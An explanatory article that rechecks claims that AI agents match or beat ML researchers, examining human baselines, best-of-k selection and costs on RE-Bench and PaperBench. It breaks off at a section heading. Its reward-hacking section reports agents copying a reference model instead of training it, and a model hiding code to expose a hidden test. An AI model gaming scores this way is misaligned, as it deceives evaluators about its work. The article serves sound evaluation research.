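# Claims that AI agents match or beat machine-learning researchers, rechecked against their human baselines

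## What a comparison with ML researchers consists of

In machine learning (ML), programs learn their behaviour from data. ML researchers and engineers design, train and improve these programs. Since 2024, AI companies and independent evaluators have published results in which AI systems do some of this work, including speeding up training code, entering data-science contests, replicating published papers and proposing new experiments. Many of these results include a comparison with people. The comparison matters outside the field too, because AI that could do ML researchers' work could also speed up the development of AI.

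The AI side of such a comparison is usually an agent, an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, and works on a task without step-by-step direction. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and rules for when to stop. The human side is the human baseline, which consists of the human score and the conditions under which people achieved it. A baseliner is a person whose work supplies the baseline.

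Headlines often report a score without its conditions. One example is Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic gives applicants for performance engineering jobs (the work of making code run fast on AI chips) a take-home exam, and within the two-hour limit the model "scored higher than any human candidate ever". A footnote adds that this score was selected from several attempts, without giving the number. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume, who designed the exam, adds that applicants could use AI tools, that the best two-hour human score came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model, and that people with unlimited time still outperformed Opus 4.5. These conditions don't make the announcement false, but they limit the comparison to job applicants working for two hours on one task, with AI help if they wanted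 it.

### Five checks

The conditions of a comparison include who the human baseliners were, how long each side had, what incentives the people had, which tools and compute each side could use, and how the evaluators scored and combined the attempts. Each can favor either the agents or the people.

The choice of people for the human baseline can change the result by an order of magnitude. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had two groups fix a small set of real issues in its own code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained that code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted but were lower than the maintainers' times predicted. The same agent can therefore look as good as a competent outsider but be a poor substitute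 for someone who knows the code. When a claim is about researchers who work on a problem every day, a baseline set by people who don't work on it favours the AI.

Using a record holder as the baseliner has the opposite effect. If 1,000 people's scores follow a normal distribution, the best score is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so that person is far harder to beat than a typical one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with people in general, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample is sensible for studying human cognition in general, but useless for supporting a claim about ML researchers. The number of baseliners also matters. With five baseliners whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for their average is about ±0.25, which is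 wider than many of the gaps reported in headlines.

**How long each side had.** A time budget is the total working time allowed to one side, whether spent on one attempt or split over several. Short budgets favour agents because people need time to understand the problem. Hume estimates that applicants typically spend half of their two hours doing this before they optimise anything. Caps on the number of tokens (chunks of text) an agent can read and write favour people. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how long a cybersecurity task, in skilled human working time, the best models could complete 80% of the time. The length was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Both sides should also know their limits in advance. METR (2026), a note on measuring agents against people, recommends telling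 both humans and agents the budget and the scoring rule, and points out that someone who expects a week plans differently from someone who expects a day.

Low stakes for the human participants favour the AI, because an agent works the same whatever the reward and a contractor on a flat fee may not. The little direct evidence suggests the effect is modest. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions with and without a chatbot, compared a pilot that paid extra for correct answers with one that didn't. Mean accuracy was higher with the incentive in 19 of 27 combinations of maths dataset, model and answer format. If the combinations were independent, chance alone would produce 19 or more about 3% of the time, but they aren't, so this is weak evidence of a small gain. The questions were also short, and people have many more chances to slack off during eight hours of debugging.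 High stakes raise the human score, since applicants who want a job have a strong reason to try. Hume found that many applicants worked past the exam's original four-hour limit because they were enjoying it, so evaluators need to enforce a time limit if they want to prevent motivated people from taking extra time.

**Tools and compute.** *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and external tools. In ML work, AI itself is an awkward tool to equalise. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a benchmark of unusual ML problems, notes that METR let the human baseliners on its RE-Bench tasks use language models, whereas the WeirdML baseline assumes a median AI researcher with no AI help. AI help raises the human score, and the test then compares a new model alone with a person using an older one. Unequal hardware can favour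 the AI. If the agent can run experiments on a rack of processors and the person has only one, the result partly reflects that difference in hardware.

This check also covers prior knowledge of the answer. If a model's training data contains a task's solution or material close to it, which is called contamination, the agent can recall what the baseliner has to work out. Internet access during the task can have the same effect. People can have this advantage too, as a few of Anthropic's applicants had already seen the classic problem behind the exam.

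**How the evaluators scored and combined attempts.** Automatic scoring encourages reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without accomplishing the intended task. An agent that does this gets undeserved credit unless somebody reads its work or runs it on a held-out test, which uses data or tasks kept from whoever was developing the solution. Automatic scorers can also mark valid solutions as failures. In a customer-service test that Anthropic describes, the expected response was to refuse a traveller's request because the airline did not allow changes to basic economy tickets. Opus 4.5 found that the rules permitted a cabin upgrade and then a change of flight, and the benchmark marked this as a failure.

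A comparison may also treat agents' failures differently from humans'. Kwa and colleagues averaged about eight runs per agent on each task, including failures, but rated the difficulty of most tasks by how long successful human attempts took. On their longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Excluding the failed attempts makes the tasks look shorter than they were for the typical baseliner, which biases the comparison against the agents.

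### Normalised scores

Raw results on different tasks come in different units, such as seconds, error rates or accuracy. Evaluators often rescale them so that two fixed points, usually the starting code and a reference solution, become 0 and 1:

normalised score = (result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

Suppose the task is to speed up a program that takes 200 seconds, and the reference solution takes 100. A person who gets it down to 150 seconds scores 0.5, and an agent that gets it down to 100 seconds scores 1. Anyone who reaches 90 seconds scores 1.1, and anyone who slows the program to 250 seconds scores −0.5.

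The agent scored twice as high as the person, but this tells a reader very little about the difference between their programs. The agent's program is 1.5 times as fast, and the factor of two comes from where the evaluator put the zero. If the starting code had been worse and taken 2,000 seconds, the same programs would have scored 1 for the agent and 0.97 for the person. A score of 1 means "as good as the reference" rather than "human level", and the reference's author may have had days or weeks where the baseliners had hours.

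Some evaluators also convert scores into passes and failures. For RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues set the passing score at the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. If human scores are spread evenly around that average, a baseliner passes about half the time, so an agent that passes in half its runs has matched the baseliners but not beaten them.

### Best-of-k

An evaluator who runs an agent k times can report the average score or the highest, called the best-of-k score. The best-of-k score rises with k even though the agent stays the same.

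If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest score from k independent attempts is μ + σ·m(k), where m(k) depends only on k. This follows because the chance that all k attempts fall below some value x is the chance that one does, raised to the power k. There is no general exact formula for m(k), but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it by numerical integration. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation that agrees closely: (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴.

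A second, more intuitive quantity is the probability that the best of k agent attempts beats a single human attempt. If all k + 1 scores come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so this probability is k/(k + 1). This holds for any continuous distribution.

| Agent attempts (k) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of beating one attempt by an equally able person |
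|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 150 | 2.65 | 99.3% |

With 150 attempts, an agent exactly as good as the person wins almost every time. Even if the agent's average result were two standard deviations worse than the person's, its expected best result would still be above the person's average.

The effect grows with σ, which here means the standard deviation of one agent's scores across repeated attempts at one task. If an agent averages 0.5, its best score in 10 attempts is around 0.65 when σ is 0.1 and around 0.96 when σ is 0.3.

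Best-of-k can still be legitimate. On many ML tasks the agent can see its own score as it works, and joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that a scaffold could run independent attempts one after another and keep the best. A lab that wants fast code needs only the fastest version. But the selection has to use information the agent would have in real use, since picking the winner by the final hidden score amounts to showing it the answers. The humans also need a comparable chance to select their best attempt, or readers should at least be told that they had none.

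Measurement noise also inflates the best score among several attempts. If half of the variance in scores is measurement error, half of the expected gain from picking the best attempt disappears when the winner is retested. METR (2026) saw this problem when it had agents try to cut the training time of a small language model. The best result so far in each run improved steadily for every model. But when METR retested the final programs from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it found no improvement over the starting code.

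### Three ways to equalise effort

"The same effort" can mean the same elapsed time, the same labour hours or the same cost. Matching elapsed time doesn't limit how many copies of an agent can run in parallel. Labour hours add up the working time of every copy. Cost is the total spent on wages, tokens and computer time.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A person works for eight hours at $150 an hour, uses $400 of computer time on experiments, and averages a normalised score of 0.8. An agent's runs last two hours each, and their scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each run costs $20 in tokens and $380 in computer time, and the people running the agent may submit its best run.

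| What the two sides have in common | Agent runs this allows | Agent's expected best | Ahead of the person's 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 labour hours | 4 | 0.71 | No |
| 8 hours of elapsed time, with ten copies at once | 40 | 0.93 | Yes |
| $1,200, counting wages and tokens only | 60 | 0.96 | Yes |
| $1,600, counting experiments as well | 4 | 0.71 | No |

Every row compares the same agent with the same person, and which row is right depends on the question. A company with a deadline cares about elapsed time, and one deciding whether to hire cares about cost. Labour hours are the traditional unit of human effort, but it is hard to name a decision that depends on agent-hours themselves.

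joelbkr, who works at METR, prefers all-in cost for economic decisions and thinks agents would look considerably better by it. On WeirdML a run costs at most a few dollars, while the benchmark's author estimates that a person would need a few hours on each task, or hundreds of dollars of labour. The last row of the table is the caution to set against this. In METR's own runs on the small language model, experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most attempts, so a comparison that counts only tokens would have missed most of the bill. (METR thinks a better scaffold would have wasted less.)

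Comparing agents and humans at a single budget gives only one point on each side's curve of score against spending. METR's note on measurement describes these curves as s_A(x) for the agent and s_H(x) for the human. An evaluator can compare scores at a fixed budget, compare what each side spends to reach a fixed score, or find the budget at which the curves cross. METR calls this crossing point the expenditure horizon, the largest x at which s_A(x) is still at least s_H(x). In July 2026, METR judged that agents generally did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. While that pattern holds, the choice of budget strongly affects which side wins. If agents come to lead at every budget, there will be no crossing point to report, and the ratio of costs at a fixed score will be more useful.

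### What an audit of human baselines found

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, built a checklist from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They applied it to 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and concluded that most of the comparisons are not very trustworthy. They single out two common faults: many studies use too few people, and many have the people and the AI do tasks that differ in substance even when they share a name.

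This position paper set out to argue for stricter practice, and it judges baselines by its own criteria. The 115 baselines come from foundation-model evaluations in general, so the audit is a reason to be suspicious of a claim about ML research but cannot settle one.

Their checklist covers the design, execution and reporting of a baseline. The complaint about small samples concerns who the baseliners were. The complaint about mismatched tasks bears on the other checks, since a different time limit, set of tools or scoring rule can make it a different task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, sets out similar requirements in concrete terms. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and the resources they could use. If the human figure is neither an average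 nor the same statistic as the model's, developers should justify the choice. Under that rule, an evaluator who compares an agent's best of 10 attempts with a person's single attempt would have to explain why. Where no human baseline exists, developers should give the reason and provide some other point of reference.

### Restated claims and verdicts

A restated claim is the original claim rewritten so that the conditions are part of it. It follows this template:

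A comparison with ML researchers consists of an AI agent's score and a human baseline score on a set of tasks, along with how each score was combined and the conditions behind it. For the agent, those conditions are the model, the scaffold, and the time, compute and number of attempts it had. For the baseline, they are how many people took part, what kind of people they were, how much time and which tools they had, and what they stood to gain.

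A press release about the invented agent above might read "AI outperforms engineers at code optimisation". The restated claim would be that the best of the agent's 40 two-hour runs on one optimisation task scored 0.93, while engineers paid $150 an hour averaged 0.8 in single eight-hour attempts. It would also include the number of engineers and whether they had AI help. A blank in the template marks a condition that nobody can judge because the evaluators never published it.

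Once restated, a claim receives one of four verdicts, and a claim that agents fall short of people goes through the same procedure.

- *Stands as stated*: the conditions add detail, and a reader who took the original wording at face value would not have been misled.
- *Stands in a narrower form*: the measured result holds, but only for particular people, budgets, tools or scoring rules that the original wording left out.
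- *Not supported by its baseline*: the human score cannot bear the comparison, for instance because the baseliners were too few or had a different task. The claim may still be true.
- *Withdrawn*: the people who made the claim have taken it back.

The press release about the invented agent would stand in a narrower form. With equal labour hours the engineers win.

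## Recruited experts working against the clock on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is a set of seven ML research-engineering tasks that METR published in November 2024. Its human baseline is 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. METR reported that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours in total across attempts. (Tests of paper replication show a similar crossover.) METR and Google have since measured much newer models against the same 71 attempts.

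### The seven tasks

Kwa and colleagues list the tasks and how METR scores them. "Loss" is a measure of a model's prediction error.

| Task | What the person or agent has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) a model, without changing what the script does | Logarithm of the running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast low-level code for a graphics chip | Logarithm of the running time |
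| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal word table someone has scrambled | Based on the repaired model's loss |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller ones | Loss at the chosen settings, plus the error in predicting it |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without using division or exponentiation | Based on the model's loss |
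| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small 2019 model into a useful chatbot | Share of comparisons won, with another model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming puzzles in the language Rust | Share of 175 held-out puzzles solved |

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview recorded in December 2024, METR's Neev Parikh explained that METR wanted tasks on which people could make some progress early and still have room to improve after eight hours. Scores are normalised against a reference solution. He said the task's designer usually spent several days or a week writing that solution, while the recruited experts had one day to match it. According to *Evaluating frontier AI R&D capabilities of language model agents against human experts*, an anonymous summary of METR's results, 82% of the expert attempts scored above zero and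 24% matched or beat the reference.

Because the scoring uses logarithms, equal percentage cuts in running time earn equal points. If the starting script takes 200 seconds and the reference takes 100, a score of 0.5 means 141 seconds rather than the midpoint, 150.

### Splitting the time budget

The agents of 2024 made quick progress and then got stuck. Parikh says a model would write and test a solution within minutes, often had an improvement within 15 minutes, and could then spend hours repeating the same approach. METR therefore gave agents many short runs, wiped the environment between them, and kept the highest score. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 30-minute runs and OpenAI's o1-preview with two-hour runs.

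Some invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose an agent averages 0.20 after 30 minutes, 0.30 after two hours and 0.35 after eight, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. Experts average 0 after 30 minutes, 0.10 after two hours (with a standard deviation of 0.1) and 0.60 after eight. By the best-of-k arithmetic, the expected highest scores are:

| How the eight hours are spent | Agent | Experts |
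|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour attempt | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Four 2-hour attempts | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Sixteen 30-minute attempts | 0.55 | 0 |

The agent's score rises by 0.15 over the last seven and a half hours of a single long run. It rises by 0.35 if the agent uses that time for 15 fresh starts instead. Starting over severely hurts experts' results, because they have to repeat the same hours of reading on each attempt.

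With 32 hours, this agent could make 64 half-hour attempts and expect a best score of 0.67. METR had no 32-hour human attempts to compare with such a score, since it asked nobody to work longer than eight hours. To get its 32-hour human score, it repeatedly drew four eight-hour attempts at random from those at the same task, generally by four different people, and averaged the highest score from each draw. In the invented example, if the experts' eight-hour scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of four averages about 0.91.

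METR's 32-hour result represents hiring four experts for eight hours each and keeping the best piece of work. If each expert has a 24% chance of matching the reference solution, as in the real baseline, the chance that at least one of four does so is 1 − 0.76⁴, or 67%. One person working for 32 hours might do better or worse. They would have to learn the code only once and could build on their early failures, but four people are more likely to include someone who knows the right trick.

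The two-hour human score also comes from the eight-hour attempts. METR treated each person's score after two hours as the result of a two-hour run, so the agents' fourfold lead is over people who were a quarter of the way through a longer job. Parikh says people had got little done by then because they were still researching the problem and getting familiar with it, and that this preparation helped them later. Someone with a two-hour deadline would probably have read less and tried a quick fix sooner.

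The low human score also makes the ratio sensitive to small changes in that score. If experts averaged 0.1 and agents 0.4, raising the experts' average to 0.2 would cut the ratio from four to two.

Keeping the best run was legitimate on most of these tasks, because both sides could check their score as they worked and a failed attempt did no lasting damage. Scaling Law Experiment is an exception because it hides the score. Parikh stresses that plenty of real work lacks one or both of these properties. Kwa and colleagues rated RE-Bench and METR's other long tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

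### The experts and their working conditions

METR recruited its baseliners from its professional contacts, graduate students at leading PhD programmes, and applicants for its own ML engineering jobs who had passed earlier hiring rounds. It matched people to tasks that suited their experience, and most did only one. The best scores generally came from the professional contacts, some of whom were engineers with experience at leading AI companies. Parikh thinks the best people in the world would do substantially better than this group, and that including them would lower the agents' rankings.

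The 71 attempts over seven tasks average about ten per task. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 0.5, ten attempts would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.36 around the average, so the baseline for any single task depends a good deal on which experts attempted it.

The recruited experts knew ML but were new to the code, like the contractors who were much slower than METR's own maintainers. A researcher who had worked on one of these training scripts for months could skip most of the first two hours, so the two-hour result is weak evidence of how agents compare with such a person.

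The pay was good, though the exact amount is unclear. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, reads from METR's paper that an eight-hour run cost an average of $123 in tokens for an agent and, according to the transcript, $855 for a human. He then gives the ratio as 15 to 1. But $855 is only about seven times $123, and a ratio of 15 would need a payment of about $1,850, so the transcript has probably lost a digit. The hourly pay was therefore either $107 or about $230. Kwa and colleagues report the same incentives as for METR's other baselines, which included bonuses, and the job applicants had a further reason to try hard, so weak motivation is not an obvious flaw in this baseline.

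The experts and agents had the same hardware for each hour of work, and both could generally use the internet, although the agents hardly ever did. The experts in the baseline had help from 2024 chatbots, which may have raised their scores, but nobody can say by how much because METR did not record the sessions.

Other conditions held the agents back. METR had put only limited effort into their scaffolds and expected better ones to raise the scores considerably. o1-preview did much better with AIDE, open-source software that searches through versions of a single program, than with METR's simpler Modular scaffold, while Claude tended to do better with Modular.

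The eight-hour comparison is the fairest of the three, because the experts knew their deadline and each score came from one person's complete attempt. But "narrowly ahead" may understate the experts' lead. Labenz describes a chart in which the agents scored between roughly the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts' eight-hour scores. Parikh also agreed that agents given 64 hours still trailed experts given eight. Either the experts led by more than a narrow margin at eight hours, or the agents gained very little from having eight times as long.

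On the Optimize a Kernel task, o1-preview produced a faster program than any of the human baseliners did. METR's staff later wrote a better one by combining ideas from several solutions, including o1-preview's.

The 2024 claim *stands in a narrower form*. On seven self-contained tasks, the best of several short agent runs scored four times as high as recruited experts did two hours into an eight-hour attempt. The experts were well paid, could use chatbots and had not seen the code before. After the full eight hours, the average expert was ahead, and the best of four such experts scored twice as high as the best agent runs from a 32-hour budget. METR disclosed that the 32 hours were spread across attempts, but most readers would take "two hours" to mean that the experts were asked to work for two hours.

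### Google's tests of Gemini

Google uses RE-Bench to check whether a model is approaching a capability level at which its safety rules call for extra precautions. One such level is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model was still substantially below the alert threshold, the score meant to give early warning.

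Google left out the two tasks that need internet access and ran Gemini 3 Pro 24 times on each of the other five, for up to two hours per run. To simulate a 32-hour budget, it repeatedly drew 16 of the 24 runs and took the highest score from each draw. For Scaling Law Experiment it used the average instead, because that task hides the score from the agent. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other three. The human scores in Google's chart are METR's from 2024.

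Some of these conditions could have made the model look weaker than it was. Google used METR's 2024 scaffold with minimal changes and the same limit for every run, even though METR had found that the best run length varied by model.

Other conditions could have inflated its score. A draw of 16 runs from 24 with replacement includes the top run 49% of the time, so one run that gamed the scoring could set the highest score in about half the draws. Optimize LLM Foundry is particularly easy to game. Google describes reviewing shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests but mentions no such review for these runs.

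A score below the alert threshold also doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro did worse than METR's experts, because replacing a whole research team is a much higher bar than outscoring one person who is new to the code. Google's claim holds in a narrower form, which is that Gemini 3 Pro, with a 2024 scaffold and 16 two-hour attempts at each of five tasks, did not reach the score Google had chosen as a warning. thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* notes that Google reported further gains in ML research for the next version but no new alerts, and gave few details.

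Five tasks are also very few for ranking models. METR's 2025 RE-Bench evaluation of OpenAI's o3 also used five, and o3 scored below some other models. A commenter on *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* advised against giving that result much weight because the sample was small.

### Passing a threshold

METR now uses RE-Bench mainly as part of a larger set of tasks, and counts a run as a pass if it reaches the experts' average for a full day's work. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates calculated from the run logs that METR has released. These are some of them:

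| Model | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| o3 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| o1-preview | 1% |

Stanford AIMS Lab doesn't say how many runs each figure is based on, but Opus 4.6's unrounded rate of 97.44% fits 38 passes in 39 runs.

Pass rates in the table climb from 9% to 97%. The two models at the bottom are the ones METR highlighted in 2024, when agents scored four times as high as the experts at two hours. They do badly here partly because a run that just misses the pass mark counts the same as one that achieves nothing. Each run also counts separately, whereas the 2024 comparison credited agents with the best of many tries, so a pass rate is a tougher test in that respect.

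An agent can pass 97% of the time without outscoring 97% of the experts. Suppose that on some task half the experts score 0.2 and the other half score 1.1. Their average, 0.65, becomes the pass mark. An agent that always scores 0.7 will pass every time but lose to half the experts. It will lose to the best of four randomly chosen experts 94% of the time.

A high pass rate can show that a model reliably reaches the average expert score in a single run. Assuming that the experts would pass about half the time, Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had overtaken them. Parikh had said in December 2024 that parity with equal eight-hour budgets could well arrive in 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab doesn't give the length of the runs, so it is unclear whether these budgets were equal.

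Newer models may also have an advantage over the 2024 agents because they could have seen the tasks and those agents' transcripts in training. METR designed the tasks so that no solutions would be online, but it then published the transcripts, and the tasks are now public too. The human baseline hasn't changed since 2024, and the same experts would probably score higher today with current AI tools.

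### Reward hacking

The larger doubt about the pass rates is whether agents achieved them without cheating. On Optimize LLM Foundry, the scoring program times the script and checks that the resulting model is close enough to a reference model. The obvious cheat is to copy the reference model and skip the training. Parikh described an agent that proposed this in 2024 and planned to make small random changes to some of the copied model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to simulate training.

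Cheating was a curiosity in 2024 but became routine with later models. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, METR reported cheating in almost 100% of runs on this task. The paper's own repeat found that o3 cheated in all ten runs, though only another AI model judged whether it had cheated. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, also published the repeat. Ten out of ten is also compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%.

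Asking agents not to cheat doesn't help much. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints METR's figures from June 2025 for five versions of the instructions. Agents cheated in 80% of runs with the original wording and in 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 70% when METR told them that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers, and 95% when it asked for only the methods the designer probably intended. All the figures are multiples of five, which would fit 20 runs per version. If so, the gap between 80% and 95% is only three runs, too few to show that asking for the intended methods increased cheating.

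By 2026, how METR treated these runs could determine its results. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test. The estimates below cover the whole task set, not RE-Bench alone.

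| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting the cheating runs as failures probably understates what the model could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating were impossible. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

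Stanford AIMS Lab doesn't say how its RE-Bench pass rates treat cheating. If cheating counts as failure, that might explain why GPT-5.3-Codex passed less often than the older GPT-5. If some cheating went undetected, the highest rates are too high. Nobody can audit the human attempts in the same way, because METR didn't record them. It did record the people who did its other long tasks, partly to prevent cheating.

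Restated, the 2026 claim is that single runs of Claude Opus 4.6 reached the average score of the 2024 experts' full-day attempts 97% of the time. The number of runs, their length and the treatment of any cheating are not given. The claim *stands in a narrower form*, as a statement about reaching the experts' average. The stronger claim that Opus 4.6 beats ML experts at these tasks is *not supported by its baseline*, because reaching the average doesn't show how many of the experts the model outscored. METR could settle that by publishing the model's percentiles among the 71 attempts, as it did for the 2024 agents.

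## Recruited PhDs replicating papers on PaperBench

PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can read a published ML paper and rebuild its experiments from scratch, a longer and messier job than those in RE-Bench. OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025 with a human baseline from eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in ML. On three papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. In December 2025, the developers of the DeepCode agent announced that it had surpassed the PhDs, but they had used a version of the test that grades code without running it. On the full test, agents built on models from spring 2026 still scored below 41.4%.

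### The task and its rubric

For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had highlighted. They excluded papers that needed several linked machines, closed models or new data from human participants. They also wanted an author of each paper to help write the marking scheme, and 20 of the 42 authors they approached agreed.

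An agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It has to write the code for the experiments and a script that runs all of it. It can browse the internet but must not open the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Ten of 646 agent runs broke this rule, and the evaluators gave them zero. When the agent finishes, the evaluators copy its work to a fresh machine and run the script there, which helps them spot results that the agent typed in by hand.

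Submissions are marked against a rubric that nobody attempting the task sees. The rubric is a tree whose tips are requirements that a submission either passes or fails, and there are 8,316 of these across the 20 papers. A submission passes a Code Development requirement if its code looks correct, an Execution requirement if the script ran that code successfully, and a Result Match requirement if the outcome agrees with the paper. Every branch is weighted by importance, and its score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

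Here is an invented rubric for a very small paper, with one submission's results:

| Branch (weight) | Requirement (weight) | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training method (3) | The code implements the method (1) | Code Development | Pass |
| | The script trains a model with it (1) | Execution | Fail |
| | The error falls as the paper reports (2) | Result Match | Fail |
| Older method, for comparison (1) | The code implements the method (1) | Code Development | Pass |
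| | The script trains a model with it (1) | Execution | Pass |

The new method scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25, and the older one scores 1. The whole submission scores (3 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4, or 44%.

The full test is expensive, so OpenAI also released a cheaper variant called PaperBench Code-Dev. It keeps only the Code Development requirements and skips running the script. The invented submission would score 100% on it.

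### The AI judge

Grading one submission by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead. For each requirement, the model takes the paper and the most relevant files as input and outputs whether the submission passes.

PaperBench compares its judge's decisions with hand grading of partial replications of five papers. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes that it found. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The o3-mini judge scored 0.83 overall, with 0.94 on Result Match, 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. It is therefore weakest at judging whether code is correct by reading it, which is the only kind of grading in Code-Dev.

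Random mistakes by the judge partly cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but a consistent bias does not. For example, a judge that scored tidy, plausible code too highly would favour whichever side wrote more of it.

### What happened in April 2025

The agent in the human comparison was o1 in a scaffold called IterativeAgent, which made the model keep working until its time ran out. The scaffold raised o1's average over all 20 papers from 13.2% to 24.4% in 12-hour runs, but lowered the average of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 21.0% to 16.1%. Starace and colleagues expected better scaffolds to improve all of these scores.

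PaperBench ran o1 for 36 hours and graded its work at intervals. o1 was ahead of the PhDs at first but made little progress after the first hour. The PhDs started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. People also overtook AI agents on RE-Bench, but sooner. The comparison began with four papers, but the human work on one of them stopped at 24 hours, so the 48-hour score covers the other three.

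Splitting the scores by type of requirement shows how far both sides were from replicating anything completely:

| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |
| o1 after 36 hours, 20 papers | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |

The rows cover different sets of papers, so the gaps between them are only approximate. Even the best PhDs, who wrote most of the code, earned less than a tenth of the credit for matching the published results. The agents' submitted scripts ran for five and a half minutes on average, which is very short for a set of ML experiments.

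### The PhDs and their working conditions

The eight participants came from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Starace and colleagues screened their CVs and gave them a technical test in ML and in Git, a tool for managing versions of code. The eight made 12 attempts, three on each of the four papers, and worked on the papers they felt most confident about replicating. That makes them a stronger baseline than eight PhDs with randomly assigned papers would be, although a lab replicating a paper would also look for someone who knew the area.

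The PhDs worked part-time over four weeks. After the first week, the evaluators graded all three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue. The 48-hour score therefore comes from one person per paper, the one who was ahead after the first week.

Participants logged their 48 hours on a timesheet and included the time their experiments ran overnight, so they may have worked a good deal less than 48 hours. This is a fair way to match o1, whose time limit also included the time its experiments ran. But a person who works part-time for a month can think about a problem between sessions without using up any of the 48 hours, and o1 had no equivalent.

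Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline is for PhDs working with the AI help of the time. Most attempts had the same graphics chip as the agents, an Nvidia A10, but four of the 12 had a faster A100 because A10s were in short supply. Starace and colleagues think this made no significant difference, since the final script ran on an A10 for everyone. Faster experiments could still have left those four participants more time for other work, but most of the human score came from writing code, where a faster chip helps less.

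Starace and colleagues don't report what the participants were paid or mention any bonus for a good score. Their figure of $100 an hour is a hypothetical wage for human graders, which they used to show how much the AI judge saves. A 12-hour o1 run cost about $400 in model fees, but comparing o1 with the participants at equal cost would require knowing their pay.

### Best of three against an average

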